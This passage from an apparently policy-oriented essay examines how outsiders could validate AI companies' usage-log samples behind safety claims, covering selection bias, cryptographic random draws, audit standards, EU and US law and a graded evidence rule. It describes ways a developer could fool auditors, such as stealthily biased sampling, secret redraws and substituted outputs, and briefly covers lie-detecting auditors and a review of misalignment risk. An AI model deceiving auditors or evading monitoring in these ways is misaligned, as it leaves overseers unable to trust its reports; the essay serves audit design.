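Because the two elections were similar, Chooi could use the 2016 correlation to adjust the 2024 responses, which reduced the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote from 13 points to 5. The adjustment needed no results from 2024, so a pollster could have made it before the election. If an AI company measured just once how much more likely harmless conversations were to enter its samples than harmful ones, outsiders could correct later estimates in the same way. The correction would stop working if the company changed which conversations it excluded or if users changed which ones they deleted.

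Without such a measurement, a researcher can still calculate how strong the selection would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Hartman and Huang do this for surveys by asking how far the weights might be from ideal ones, and how closely that error might follow the outcome. They then compare the answer with the effect of characteristics that the survey did measure. For a rare harm, the calculation is simple. If r₁/r₀ is k, the true prevalence is:

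p = pₛ / (pₛ + k(1 − pₛ))

If the observed prevalence is 0.10%, the true figure would be 0.2% if k was a half and 0.5% if k was a fifth. A company that claimed from this sample that prevalence was below 0.3% would be right as long as harmful conversations were more than about a third as likely to enter the sample as harmless ones. The calculation doesn't reveal k, but the company could use its records to check whether k was above that threshold.

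### Failed and passed benchmark tests

A benchmark test compares one feature of a sample, such as its mix of countries, with a figure for the population. If chance, differences in definitions and errors in the benchmark cannot fully explain the gap between them, the sample does not represent the population. Bradley and colleagues note that one failed test is enough to show this. Anyone who still wants to use the sample needs to give another reason to trust the result, such as evidence that harm is unrelated to whatever skewed the selection.

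The size of the failure is a poor guide to the size of the error in the prevalence estimate. In a random sample of 250,000 conversations, country A's share would almost always be within 0.2 points of 60%. A share of 62% would be a clear failure but would lower the estimate only from 0.20% to 0.195%. If both countries had the same prevalence, even a share of 80% would not bias the estimate.

Passing is much weaker evidence. The sample in the second table matches the population's mix of countries exactly but misses half the harmful conversations. As Bradley and colleagues recount, the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that samples chosen to match a population on selected characteristics could still be unrepresentative in other ways, and he introduced random sampling as an alternative.

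Passing a test can rule out some explanations for a low prevalence estimate. If the sample has the right mix of ages, a shortage of young users is not the reason. The test is most informative when the benchmark is closely related to the harm. The share of conversations about mental health would be a better check on an estimate of suicidal distress than the share from Germany, but outside benchmarks for such topics come mostly from volunteers. Even if the share of mental health conversations matched perfectly, the most severe ones could still be missing. A deliberately selected sample can also pass these tests, since a company could replace each harmful conversation with a harmless one from the same country, age group and subject.

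## Checking how a sample was drawn

A company could automate the choice of a misleading sample that passes benchmark tests. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) presents an algorithm that picks a fair-looking subset from a set of unfair decisions, while keeping the subset so similar to the full data that the two are hard to tell apart with statistical tests. The company could not do this with an auditor-drawn sample, where the records are chosen by an outside party or by a random process that the company can't influence. Outsiders can then check the procedure as well as the result.

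### A draw that the company cannot steer

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a protocol called NoCherry. They designed it mainly for secret test questions used to evaluate AI models, but it suits other private collections too. Applied to a usage log, it would work like this:

1. The company fixes an inventory, which lists every conversation eligible for selection. This is the sampling frame.
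2. The company computes a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of each conversation. A standard function turns text of any length into a short string. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same one. The company also mixes in a secret random value, called a salt, so that outsiders can't guess a short message and check whether it is on the list.
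3. The company signs the list of fingerprints and sends it to several independently run servers, which record when it arrived.
4. A few seconds later, a randomness beacon publishes a number. A beacon is a network of computers that jointly produce unpredictable numbers on a fixed schedule, in this case every three seconds.
5. A published formula combines the number with the list to select the sample. Anyone can repeat the calculation.
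6. The company produces each selected conversation and its salt, and the auditor checks that they match the fingerprint on the list. A conversation that the company cannot produce counts as a failure.

A company that knew the random number before finalizing its list could arrange the list so that the formula missed the harmful conversations. The servers' records prevent this as long as at least one of the servers the auditor relies on is honest.

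The company could also prepare several inventories with different salts and publish only the one that gives the most flattering sample. Karamuk and colleagues give the example of a 10% sample from 1,000 items, ten of them bad. A single draw has a 35% chance of missing all the bad items, but if the company secretly makes five draws, the chance that at least one misses them all is 88%. Redrawing distorts a prevalence estimate less when the sample is large. If a random sample of 250,000 conversations should contain about 500 harmful ones, the lowest of five draws would typically contain about 474.

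To prevent redraws, the auditor and the company agree on a name for the audit in advance, and the servers accept only one inventory under that name. The auditor then checks directly with the servers which inventory they hold, so the company can't secretly discard an unfavorable sample and draw another.

The calculations need little time or storage. A laptop took 0.2 seconds to salt and list 100,000 items. Each entry needs about 67 bytes, so an inventory of 25 million conversations would take about 1.7 gigabytes. However, Karamuk and colleagues tested the protocol only on local servers, not on a usage log.

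### Running the draw under aggregate access

In the last step of the protocol, the auditor sees conversations, which aggregate access does not allow. The other steps can stay the same, because the servers and the public receive only fingerprints. Instead of showing the selected conversations to the auditor, the company could run its labelling model on them on its own servers and release the totals, which would have to account for every selected record. If the formula selected 250,000 conversations, the company might report labels for 249,500 and a reason for each of the 500 it could not analyse.

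An outsider could then confirm which conversations the company should have analysed, but not that the company had run the model on those conversations instead of harmless substitutes. Secure hardware could provide evidence that it had. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes running an AI model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that is designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens inside. The hardware signs a statement about what it ran, which outsiders can use to check that the approved model and instructions were loaded, that the model evaluated the right file, and that nobody altered the output afterwards.

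For a usage log, the approved program could check each selected conversation against its fingerprint, label it, and release only the counts. The auditor would have to inspect the program beforehand and trust the processor's maker. Secure hardware can prove which model labeled the conversations, but it would not make the labels more accurate.

### When a selected record is missing

Election auditors select paper ballots from a manifest, which lists the containers of ballots and how many each holds. If they can't find a selected ballot, the method in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) is to assume that it showed whatever would most undermine the announced result, so missing ballots can't make the audit look more reassuring than it should.

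An auditor could treat every missing conversation as harmful. If the company labelled 250 of the 250,000 selected conversations as harmful and could not produce another 500, the worst case would be 750 harmful conversations. The estimate would be 0.10% if none of the missing conversations were harmful and 0.30% if they all were. To keep this range narrow for a rare harm, the company would have to produce nearly every selected record. The company could limit losses from users' deletions by analysing the sample as soon as the random number used to draw it appeared.

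### What financial auditors have to test

Financial auditors also draw conclusions from records that the audited company keeps. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British regulator's version of the international standard on audit sampling, requires every item in the population to have a chance of selection. The auditor may replace a selected item if the test does not apply to it, as with a properly voided cheque. But if the company has lost the documents and the auditor has no other suitable test, the auditor must count the item as an error.

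The standard also tells auditors to obtain evidence that the population is complete. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, similarly tells auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of any company information they use, or the company's controls over them. It also says that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, and that results from hand-picked items can't be projected to the whole population. By that rule, conversations that a developer picked because they looked suspicious could show that a harm occurs but not how common it is.

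AS 1105 separates completeness from existence, which is whether the recorded items are real. An inventory of conversations can omit real ones or include invented ones. Suppose 50,000 of a company's 25 million conversations are harmful. Leaving half of the harmful ones out of the inventory would halve the measured prevalence, and so would adding 25 million invented harmless conversations. NoCherry would confirm a fair draw from either inventory because, as Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge, its guarantee covers only what the company listed.

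These principles also apply to usage logs, but the tests are harder to carry out. An auditor can usually check a sale with the customer and the bank, but only the user and the company have a record of a private conversation. Financial auditors can also tolerate errors too small to change their overall conclusions, whereas an error of that size in a usage log could leave out every case of a harm that occurs in one conversation in 1,000.

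### Testing whether the inventory is complete

One test is to compare the inventory's totals with records kept for other purposes. Customers who use a model through a developer's API generally pay by the amount of text it processes, so the inventory should contain roughly as much text as the developer billed for. Free chat services have no invoices, but the auditor could compare the number of messages with the traffic that a separate network provider recorded.

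A large gap could reveal a missing product, a missing week or millions of invented conversations, but it would be much less likely to reveal missing harmful conversations. Omitting 25,000 harmful conversations from 25 million would change the total by only 0.1%, which failed requests or differences in counting could easily hide.

Auditors also need to check comparison figures that reach them through the company. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, a PCAOB (2025) rule covers outside information that a company passes to its financial auditors electronically. The auditors must find out where the information came from, and either test whether the company changed it or test the controls that should prevent changes.

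The auditor can also plant test conversations by opening ordinary accounts, talking to the chatbot and keeping copies. Researchers used test accounts in a similar way to check TikTok's and Meta's research interfaces. Once the company can no longer change its inventory, the auditor identifies the test conversations, and the company must supply the stored record and salt for each. The auditor can then look for their fingerprints in the inventory.

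Checking the inventory for planted conversations is far more efficient than looking for them in a sample, because the inventory should contain all of them and a sample would include very few.

If the auditor plants 300 conversations and finds them all in the inventory, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the inventory is missing less than about 1% of such conversations. The tests must be independent, so the auditor should spread them across accounts, days, countries and products. If all 300 came from one account, they might only show that the company had kept that account in the inventory.

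The limit applies only to conversations like the planted ones, which will tend to be short, harmless and from new accounts. Harmful conversations are more likely to lead to bans, and users may be more likely to delete them. A company that left out half of its harmful conversations and nothing else would still pass a test with 300 harmless ones. The auditor could write harmful test conversations, with the company's permission, and see whether they stayed in the inventory after the company banned the accounts. But someone whose delusions developed over months of conversation would be hard to imitate, and the company might recognise an imitation.

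An auditor could run more realistic tests with donated histories by looking for the donors' conversations in the inventory. Histories from donors who had experienced harm would be especially useful, although they would not show what happened to conversations the donors had already deleted.

### The sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations

Such a sample can lead to disputes even when the company does not choose the records, as a copyright case in New York shows. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI, partly over whether ChatGPT reproduces their articles. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it stored old conversations in compressed form and that searching them all would require decompressing billions of conversations. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample.

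In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million before accepting OpenAI's number. OpenAI made a list of conversation metadata, such as dates, and gave it to the publishers, who used it in August to select nearly 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the result as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that left out business, education and API customers.

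The next dispute was over how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI wanted to search it and provide only conversations related to the publishers' work. The publishers would then have missed any copied article that the search terms failed to find. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant and that releasing them would invade users' privacy. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

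In July 2026 the publishers suing OpenAI asked the court to bar the company from relying on the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of those the publishers had selected, and redacted so much text that the sample was unusable. OpenAI disputes their account and accuses them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

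If OpenAI did replace conversations because it had deleted the originals, an auditor following the financial-audit rule would count each missing original as an error and would not accept the substitute. The publishers could at least compare what they received with their own list, but outsiders would have no such list if the developer drew the sample.

The completeness of OpenAI's records also came into question. In March 2026 Wang ordered the company to hand over another 88 million conversations, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as "recently discovered". *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that they dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. They may therefore be especially likely to contain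 copied articles. If the metadata list left them out, even a random selection from it would have missed them.

The court had also considered whether deletions might hide evidence, since people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete the conversation afterwards. In May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). OpenAI's *Proposed Order Re: Conversation Data Sampling* (2025) then set out a way to test whether deletions mattered. OpenAI would draw two random samples of 5 million rows each from a month of American consumer use, one from all the data and one that left out temporary chats and chats users had deleted. It would search both samples for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall", then give the publishers the number of matches.

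A developer could use the same design to measure selection bias in a study of harm. If 0.20% of conversations in the full sample were harmful, but only 0.15% in the sample without deleted chats, leaving them out would lower the estimate by a quarter. The developer would have to count the deleted conversations before permanently erasing them, but it could publish the two percentages without releasing any text.

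### Whether more data can replace access

An auditor who can't get enough access may be offered more data instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this trade for audits of AI models, though not of usage logs. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how many queries each could use, how large it was, and how much of the target model it could see, from the output alone to the layers of internal calculations behind it.

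A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries improved estimates of this gap more than greater access to the model did. With larger networks, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while greater access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The model's outputs already contain the information needed to calculate the gap, since it depends only on their averages.

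Access to a model's internal layers was more valuable for detecting lies by language models. Goyal and colleagues scored auditors by their chance of ranking a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the internal layers averaged 0.90. With a view of one layer, they averaged 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the auditors had not trained on.

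In another test, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's final yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, regardless of how many queries they made. They did better only when they could see more of the model.

Prevalence is an average, like the fairness gap, so more records make the estimate more precise if they are genuine and fairly selected. Detecting substituted conversations is more like the test with the dishonest developer, because an auditor who received only totals could ask for ten times as many conversations and still not know whether they were the ones randomly selected. Checking the conversations against the fingerprints would show whether they were, even for a small sample.

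## Whether validation can be required before a safety claim

Most checks on samples of AI conversations are possible only if companies agree to them or the law requires them. Validation means testing a sample against the population it is supposed to represent, by comparing it with benchmarks, checking how the company drew it and measuring its labelling errors. Whether anyone can require validation before a safety claim depends on the law, whether the checks are practical, and how much a sample that passed them would prove.

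### What European law requires of ChatGPT

Under the Digital Services Act, researchers apply directly to the company for public data (Article 40(12)), while a national regulator requests non-public data on their behalf (Article 40(4)), according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

Both routes will soon apply to a chatbot. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under EU law on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

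It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The designation rests on its web search, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the company. If the chat function does not count, researchers could study how ChatGPT selects and cites websites but might have no right to data about conversations on suicide or delusions.

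The public route offers little help with private conversations because it covers only what is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That might include chats that users have published through a link, but not other chats.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) governs requests for non-public data. Its examples of data researchers can request include users' engagement histories and archives of moderated content and accounts. The list does not mention chatbot conversations, but it is open-ended. Records of moderated accounts would be especially useful because several developers leave banned users out of their own studies.

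The regulation also addresses some of the problems researchers have had with platform APIs. Companies must publish a catalogue of their data, and researchers may ask for data that is not in it. Companies must also supply documentation such as codebooks and changelogs, which can help researchers tell a change in the data from a change in users' behaviour. TikTok's API terms make researchers refresh or delete data, but under the regulation companies may require this only if the regulator's request allows it.

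However, no article requires the data to be complete or representative, and none requires the company to test it against a benchmark. Researchers would have to write the validation into their application, which can specify the scope of the data, particular attributes and the documentation they need. They could ask for:

- the number of eligible conversations, and how many each exclusion removed
- a random sample drawn by a method that they can check
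- a set of conversations labelled by both people and the model, from which to calculate error rates.

The regulator would then decide whether the request was necessary and proportionate, and could consult independent experts before deciding. If it required researchers to work in a secure computing environment, it would also have to obtain documents showing that the environment had enough computing power for the project.

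Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* describes what researchers have called the "data standoff". Applicants must specify the data they want, which can be hard from outside the company. The regulator also considers whether applicants could get the data elsewhere. If a research API already offers it, they can justify their request with evidence that the API's data is poor or unreliable, such as the studies that found missing videos and false view counts on TikTok.

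These rights belong to researchers at research organisations who are independent of commercial interests and promise to publish their results free of charge. The rights do not require OpenAI to validate its own figures before using them in a safety claim.

### Enforcement after the fact

European regulators acted against poor data access only after researchers had struggled with it. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, reports that in the first year of access to public data, researchers faced inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and problems with data quality.

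In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its archive of advertisements, and giving researchers too little access. Bekavac and Mayer describe it as a fine for the last of these. Because it covered all three, the fine is a poor guide to what bad research data alone would cost a company.

The Commission had also announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok were in breach of Article 40(12), partly because their tools left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. These findings are not final and can be contested, but they suggest that the Commission interprets a duty to give access as a duty to give usable data. However, Bekavac and Mayer note that the law does not clearly define "publicly accessible data", which lets platforms decide which formats, accounts and historical records to include.

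On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of commitments by Meta legally binding. *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA* describes these as concerning how users report illegal content and complain about moderation decisions. They do not resolve the finding about researchers' access.

This kind of enforcement depends on someone noticing the fault, which is much harder with private conversations than with public videos. A duty to supply good data about chatbots would therefore need a check built into the access.

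### American laws and commitments

American lawmakers have concentrated on catastrophic risks, and neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a representative sample of usage logs. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

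SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most harms that researchers look for in usage logs affect one person at a time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares four categories of AI risk with existing laws and company policies, and finds that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out what it calls emergent social phenomena, such as chatbots facilitating self-harm or addiction to AI.

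SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption might protect a developer that underestimated dangerous use because its sample left out banned accounts, unless the developer should have known about the bias.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could examine usage logs if a developer relied on them to show that its safeguards worked, but that would not amount to a duty to validate every sample behind a safety claim.

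The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) is a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

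A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Evaluators with access to a company's systems could check how it samples conversations. But the reported terms of the Illinois law, the accord and the draft bill don't include a representative sample of usage logs.

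Nothing about usage logs would prevent the law from requiring validation before a safety claim. Financial auditors already have to test whether the records a company gives them are complete. For now, a developer can publish a prevalence figure in Europe or the United States without first showing that the sample supports it.

### Proposals for deeper access

When Nicholas wrote a 2024 report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil rights organisation, AI companies gave outsiders almost no information about how people used their products. Nicholas proposed tools for donating chats, regular statistics on sensitive uses such as health care, and trials of direct access for researchers. Nicholas also asked lawmakers to protect researchers who collect chats with users' consent through tools the company has not authorised.

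Companies have since adopted versions of some of these ideas, including OpenAI's monthly statistics and Anthropic's pilot. Nicholas warns that companies can leave the methods behind their transparency reports unclear and use the reports to serve their own interests. Legal protection for donated chats would give auditors more material to compare with company figures, but it would not give them a full population benchmark.

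The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, has proposed a shared system for querying several companies' logs, modeled on the US drug regulator's Sentinel system for monitoring the safety of medicines. In Sentinel, hospitals and insurers keep their own health records and send back only the answers to researchers' questions. With a similar system for chatbots, researchers could ask every company the same question using the same definition of harm, which would remove one reason the companies' figures differ.

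But Sentinel's design is a form of aggregate access, and it does not reveal whether a company has left conversations out. The Center for Humane Technology itself says that researchers who work with AI companies must trust that the data is "accurate and whole". NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics asks for something closer to validation. Its *Comments on Ofcom’s Call for Evidence on Researcher Access* (2025), a submission to the British communications regulator, argues that whichever bodies run data sharing must be able to audit the quality of the data platforms provide.

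Brundage and colleagues propose audits of whole companies at four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors get more access and leave fewer assumptions untested.

| Level | Length of audit | What auditors still assume | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | The areas they sampled are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving them | About $1 million or more |
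| AAL-3 | Several years | Their monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors at AAL-2 would receive samples of the logs that record how a company trained and tested its models. These logs are different from users' conversations. AAL-2 also depends on the assumption that the sampled areas are representative, which is what validating a usage log would test.

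For the highest levels, the proposal includes randomly sampling logs to detect whether a company has withheld or selectively disclosed information. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 was infeasible. Checking a sample of conversations requires neither level, because it is a much smaller task than ruling out deception across an entire company. A company could combine an AAL-2 audit with the cryptographic method for proving that it sampled fairly.

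### Examples that changed METR's judgement

Anthropic said that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR, a partner in Anthropic's pilot, assessed this claim in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which shows what an outside reviewer can learn from evidence the public does not have.

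METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that do not appear in the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

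These examples did not have to be representative to change METR's view. If a company describes a safeguard as reliable, a few clear failures can cast doubt on that description. Estimating how often the safeguard fails would require a fair sample of the situations in which it should have worked.

Keeping such examples private may be justified, since details of a monitoring system's weaknesses could help people get around it. An outside reviewer who sees them in confidence can still tell the public how they affect the conclusion. However, METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, so its agreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence than its criticism of the monitoring.

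### What a validated figure would prove

If OpenAI published a prevalence estimate for signs of psychosis, and an auditor confirmed the sampling frame, the random draw and the labelling error rates, the estimate would be good evidence about the conversations in that frame, for the period and definition used. It would not show whether ChatGPT caused the symptoms or what users did after closing the app.

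The figure might also not apply to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for auditing a company's most visible or best-behaved system and treating the result as typical. A developer might have a well-validated figure for its consumer chat service while customers used another version with weaker filters. The figure could also go out of date if the company changed a filter, added memory to the chatbot or connected it to a new tool.

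The unit of sampling matters too. The Center for Humane Technology wants researchers to be able to follow an anonymous user across sessions, because some patterns emerge only over time. Even a perfectly random sample of single conversations could miss a user's growing dependence over several months if each day's messages looked harmless.

Matching population benchmarks proves even less, because a sample with the right mix of users can still lack the harmful conversations. If the law required only benchmark matching, companies could pass without testing for the errors that matter most. The law would also have to require checks on how the sample was drawn, what was excluded and how the data was labeled.

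### Objections to a requirement

Privacy is the most serious objection to giving outsiders the text of conversations, but validation requires less text than research does. An auditor can check a random draw using fingerprints of the conversations, and the company's authorised staff can read the ones needed to measure labelling errors. Where outsiders need the text, they can work in a secure environment whose operator controls and logs access, as the EU regulation requires.

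Some conflict with privacy remains. To measure how much deleted chats would change an estimate, a company must analyse them before erasing them, which some users would not want. A published count of two or three cases could also help someone identify the people involved. The company could give the auditor the exact count and publish a range, though this would make the public figure less precise.

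Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their logs private. Nicholas notes that competitors could use a chatbot's outputs to reverse engineer it or build a cheaper copy, and that companies may not want the public to know about unsavoury uses. Only the risk from competitors involves trade secrets, and embarrassment does not justify hiding a harm. Under the EU regulation, commercial considerations should not automatically justify refusing access, although they can justify stricter conditions. Companies already share confidential information during mergers by restricting it to separate "clean teams". An auditor could similarly see the traffic totals in confidence and publish only the percentages needed to interpret the sample.

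The cost depends on what the audit covers. An AAL-2 audit costing $1 million would be 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the RAISE Act's $500 million threshold. Validating a single figure should cost much less. If reading and labelling a conversation took five minutes, 1,000 conversations would take one person about 83 hours. A revenue threshold would exempt smaller companies, which would find even this harder to afford. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics makes a similar point about the burden of data-sharing duties on small platforms.

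Delay is a bigger problem. Under the EU regulation, the regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send a researcher's request to the company. If the company disputes the request and the two sides go to mediation, the deadlines for that stage add another 65 working days. The total is 145 working days, or 29 working weeks, not counting the time the regulator needs to consider the company's objections. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks.

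A company could reduce the delay by having an auditor approve its sampling and labelling procedure in advance, then checking new results automatically. Changes to the exclusions, the labelling model or the product would trigger another review. Urgent warnings should not have to wait for validation. If a developer found that a new feature was encouraging self-harm, delaying the announcement until someone had validated the estimate of how common the problem was would be dangerous.

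A more fundamental objection is that no outside source provides the true prevalence of most harms in chatbot conversations, so there is nothing to validate a company's estimate against. This is a good argument against requiring the estimate to match a benchmark. But even without a benchmark, a developer can compare results with and without deleted chats, sample conversations by a verifiable method and have people check the labels. These steps would test the main reasons to doubt the estimate, though they would leave some uncertainty about harms that the definition did not cover.

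### The risk of losing useful research

Requiring full validation before any partner publishes anything could do more harm than the errors it prevents. Anthropic did not have to let outside groups choose questions about its users, and under such a rule it might have decided against the pilot. The public would then have learned less.

Even a rough figure can help with some decisions. Nicholas describes how Google stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections after researchers found that leading chatbots often gave wrong information about American elections. Without data on how many people used Gemini for this purpose, nobody outside Google could judge whether the restriction blocked more misinformation than useful answers. An estimate off by a factor of two would still have helped show whether this use was common or very rare.

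The rule could also give companies power over their critics. A researcher with donated chats usually cannot validate them against the full log, because only the company has it. If researchers needed validation before publishing, a company could block an unfavourable study by refusing to cooperate.

Both problems shrink if validation is required for claims rather than for access, and if whoever controls the records has to do it. Developers could still share imperfect samples, and researchers could still describe what they found in them. A developer would need validation only before presenting a result as true of its users or its product. Outside researchers would have to explain how they obtained their data and limit their conclusions accordingly.

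Some developers might respond to a validation requirement by publishing less, since they would have nothing to validate if they made no safety claims. The requirement would therefore work best alongside a right of access like the one in Article 40 or a duty to report certain figures.

### A rule graded by claim

A blanket rule would require a validated sample for every safety claim based on usage logs. It would be simple to state and hard to evade through careful wording, but it would delay reports of real cases even when no representative sample is needed.

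The Center for Humane Technology gives the example of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. The organisation advised his family's lawyers and argues that the chatbot contributed to his death. According to court filings, which quote parts of his conversations, ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times more often than he did. Whether the chatbot contributed to his death is a separate question from what it wrote, and a random sample of other people's chats would settle neither. Records like these can justify an investigation even if nobody knows how common such conversations are.

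A graded rule would ask for more evidence as the claim became more dependent on the whole population.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The harm occurs | At least one genuine case, confirmed by someone who has examined the conversation or other records | The case may be very unusual |
| The harm is rising or falling | The same exclusions, selection rule and definition throughout; labelling error rates for each period; a check that the mix of users has not changed in a way that explains the trend | The level may be wrong even if the direction is right |
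| The harm has a given prevalence | Counts for each exclusion; a random draw that outsiders can check; error rates from the same traffic; a range that allows for missing records | The figure may not apply to other products or definitions |
| The harm is absent or very rare | All the evidence for a prevalence claim; tests showing that the frame includes the riskiest users and products; a measured sensitivity; a stated upper limit | Rarer cases may exist below the limit |

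Companies could try to avoid the stricter requirements by using vague words, such as calling a harm "rare" or a risk "low", instead of giving a number. A graded rule should require the company to state the number, so that an auditor can work out how much evidence the claim needs.

For example, suppose a developer claims that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, and that people who checked every flagged conversation in its sample found no genuine cases. The rule of three gives the minimum sample size:

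n = 3 / (L × s × k)

Here L is the claimed limit, s is the labelling model's sensitivity, and k is how likely harmful conversations are to enter the sample compared with harmless ones. If the model catches every case and selection is fair, the developer needs 30,000 conversations. If the model catches half the cases and harmful conversations are half as likely to be included, it needs:

3 / (0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 120,000

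The developer can easily analyse 120,000 conversations, but will find it difficult to show that s and k are at least a half. If several conversations came from the same person, the sample would have to be larger still.

The evidence for a trend could be less demanding. A developer that changed its labelling model could run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a month, so that outsiders could see how much of a rise or fall came from the change. For a new exclusion, it could publish results with and without the affected users.

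Lawmakers would not need a separate system to apply such a rule. From 2028, Illinois auditors could check claims against the table's requirements, and European regulators could approve research requests that include the necessary counts and error rates. The internal-control standards due under the White House accord in January 2027 could include these requirements sooner, although companies would adopt the standards voluntarily.
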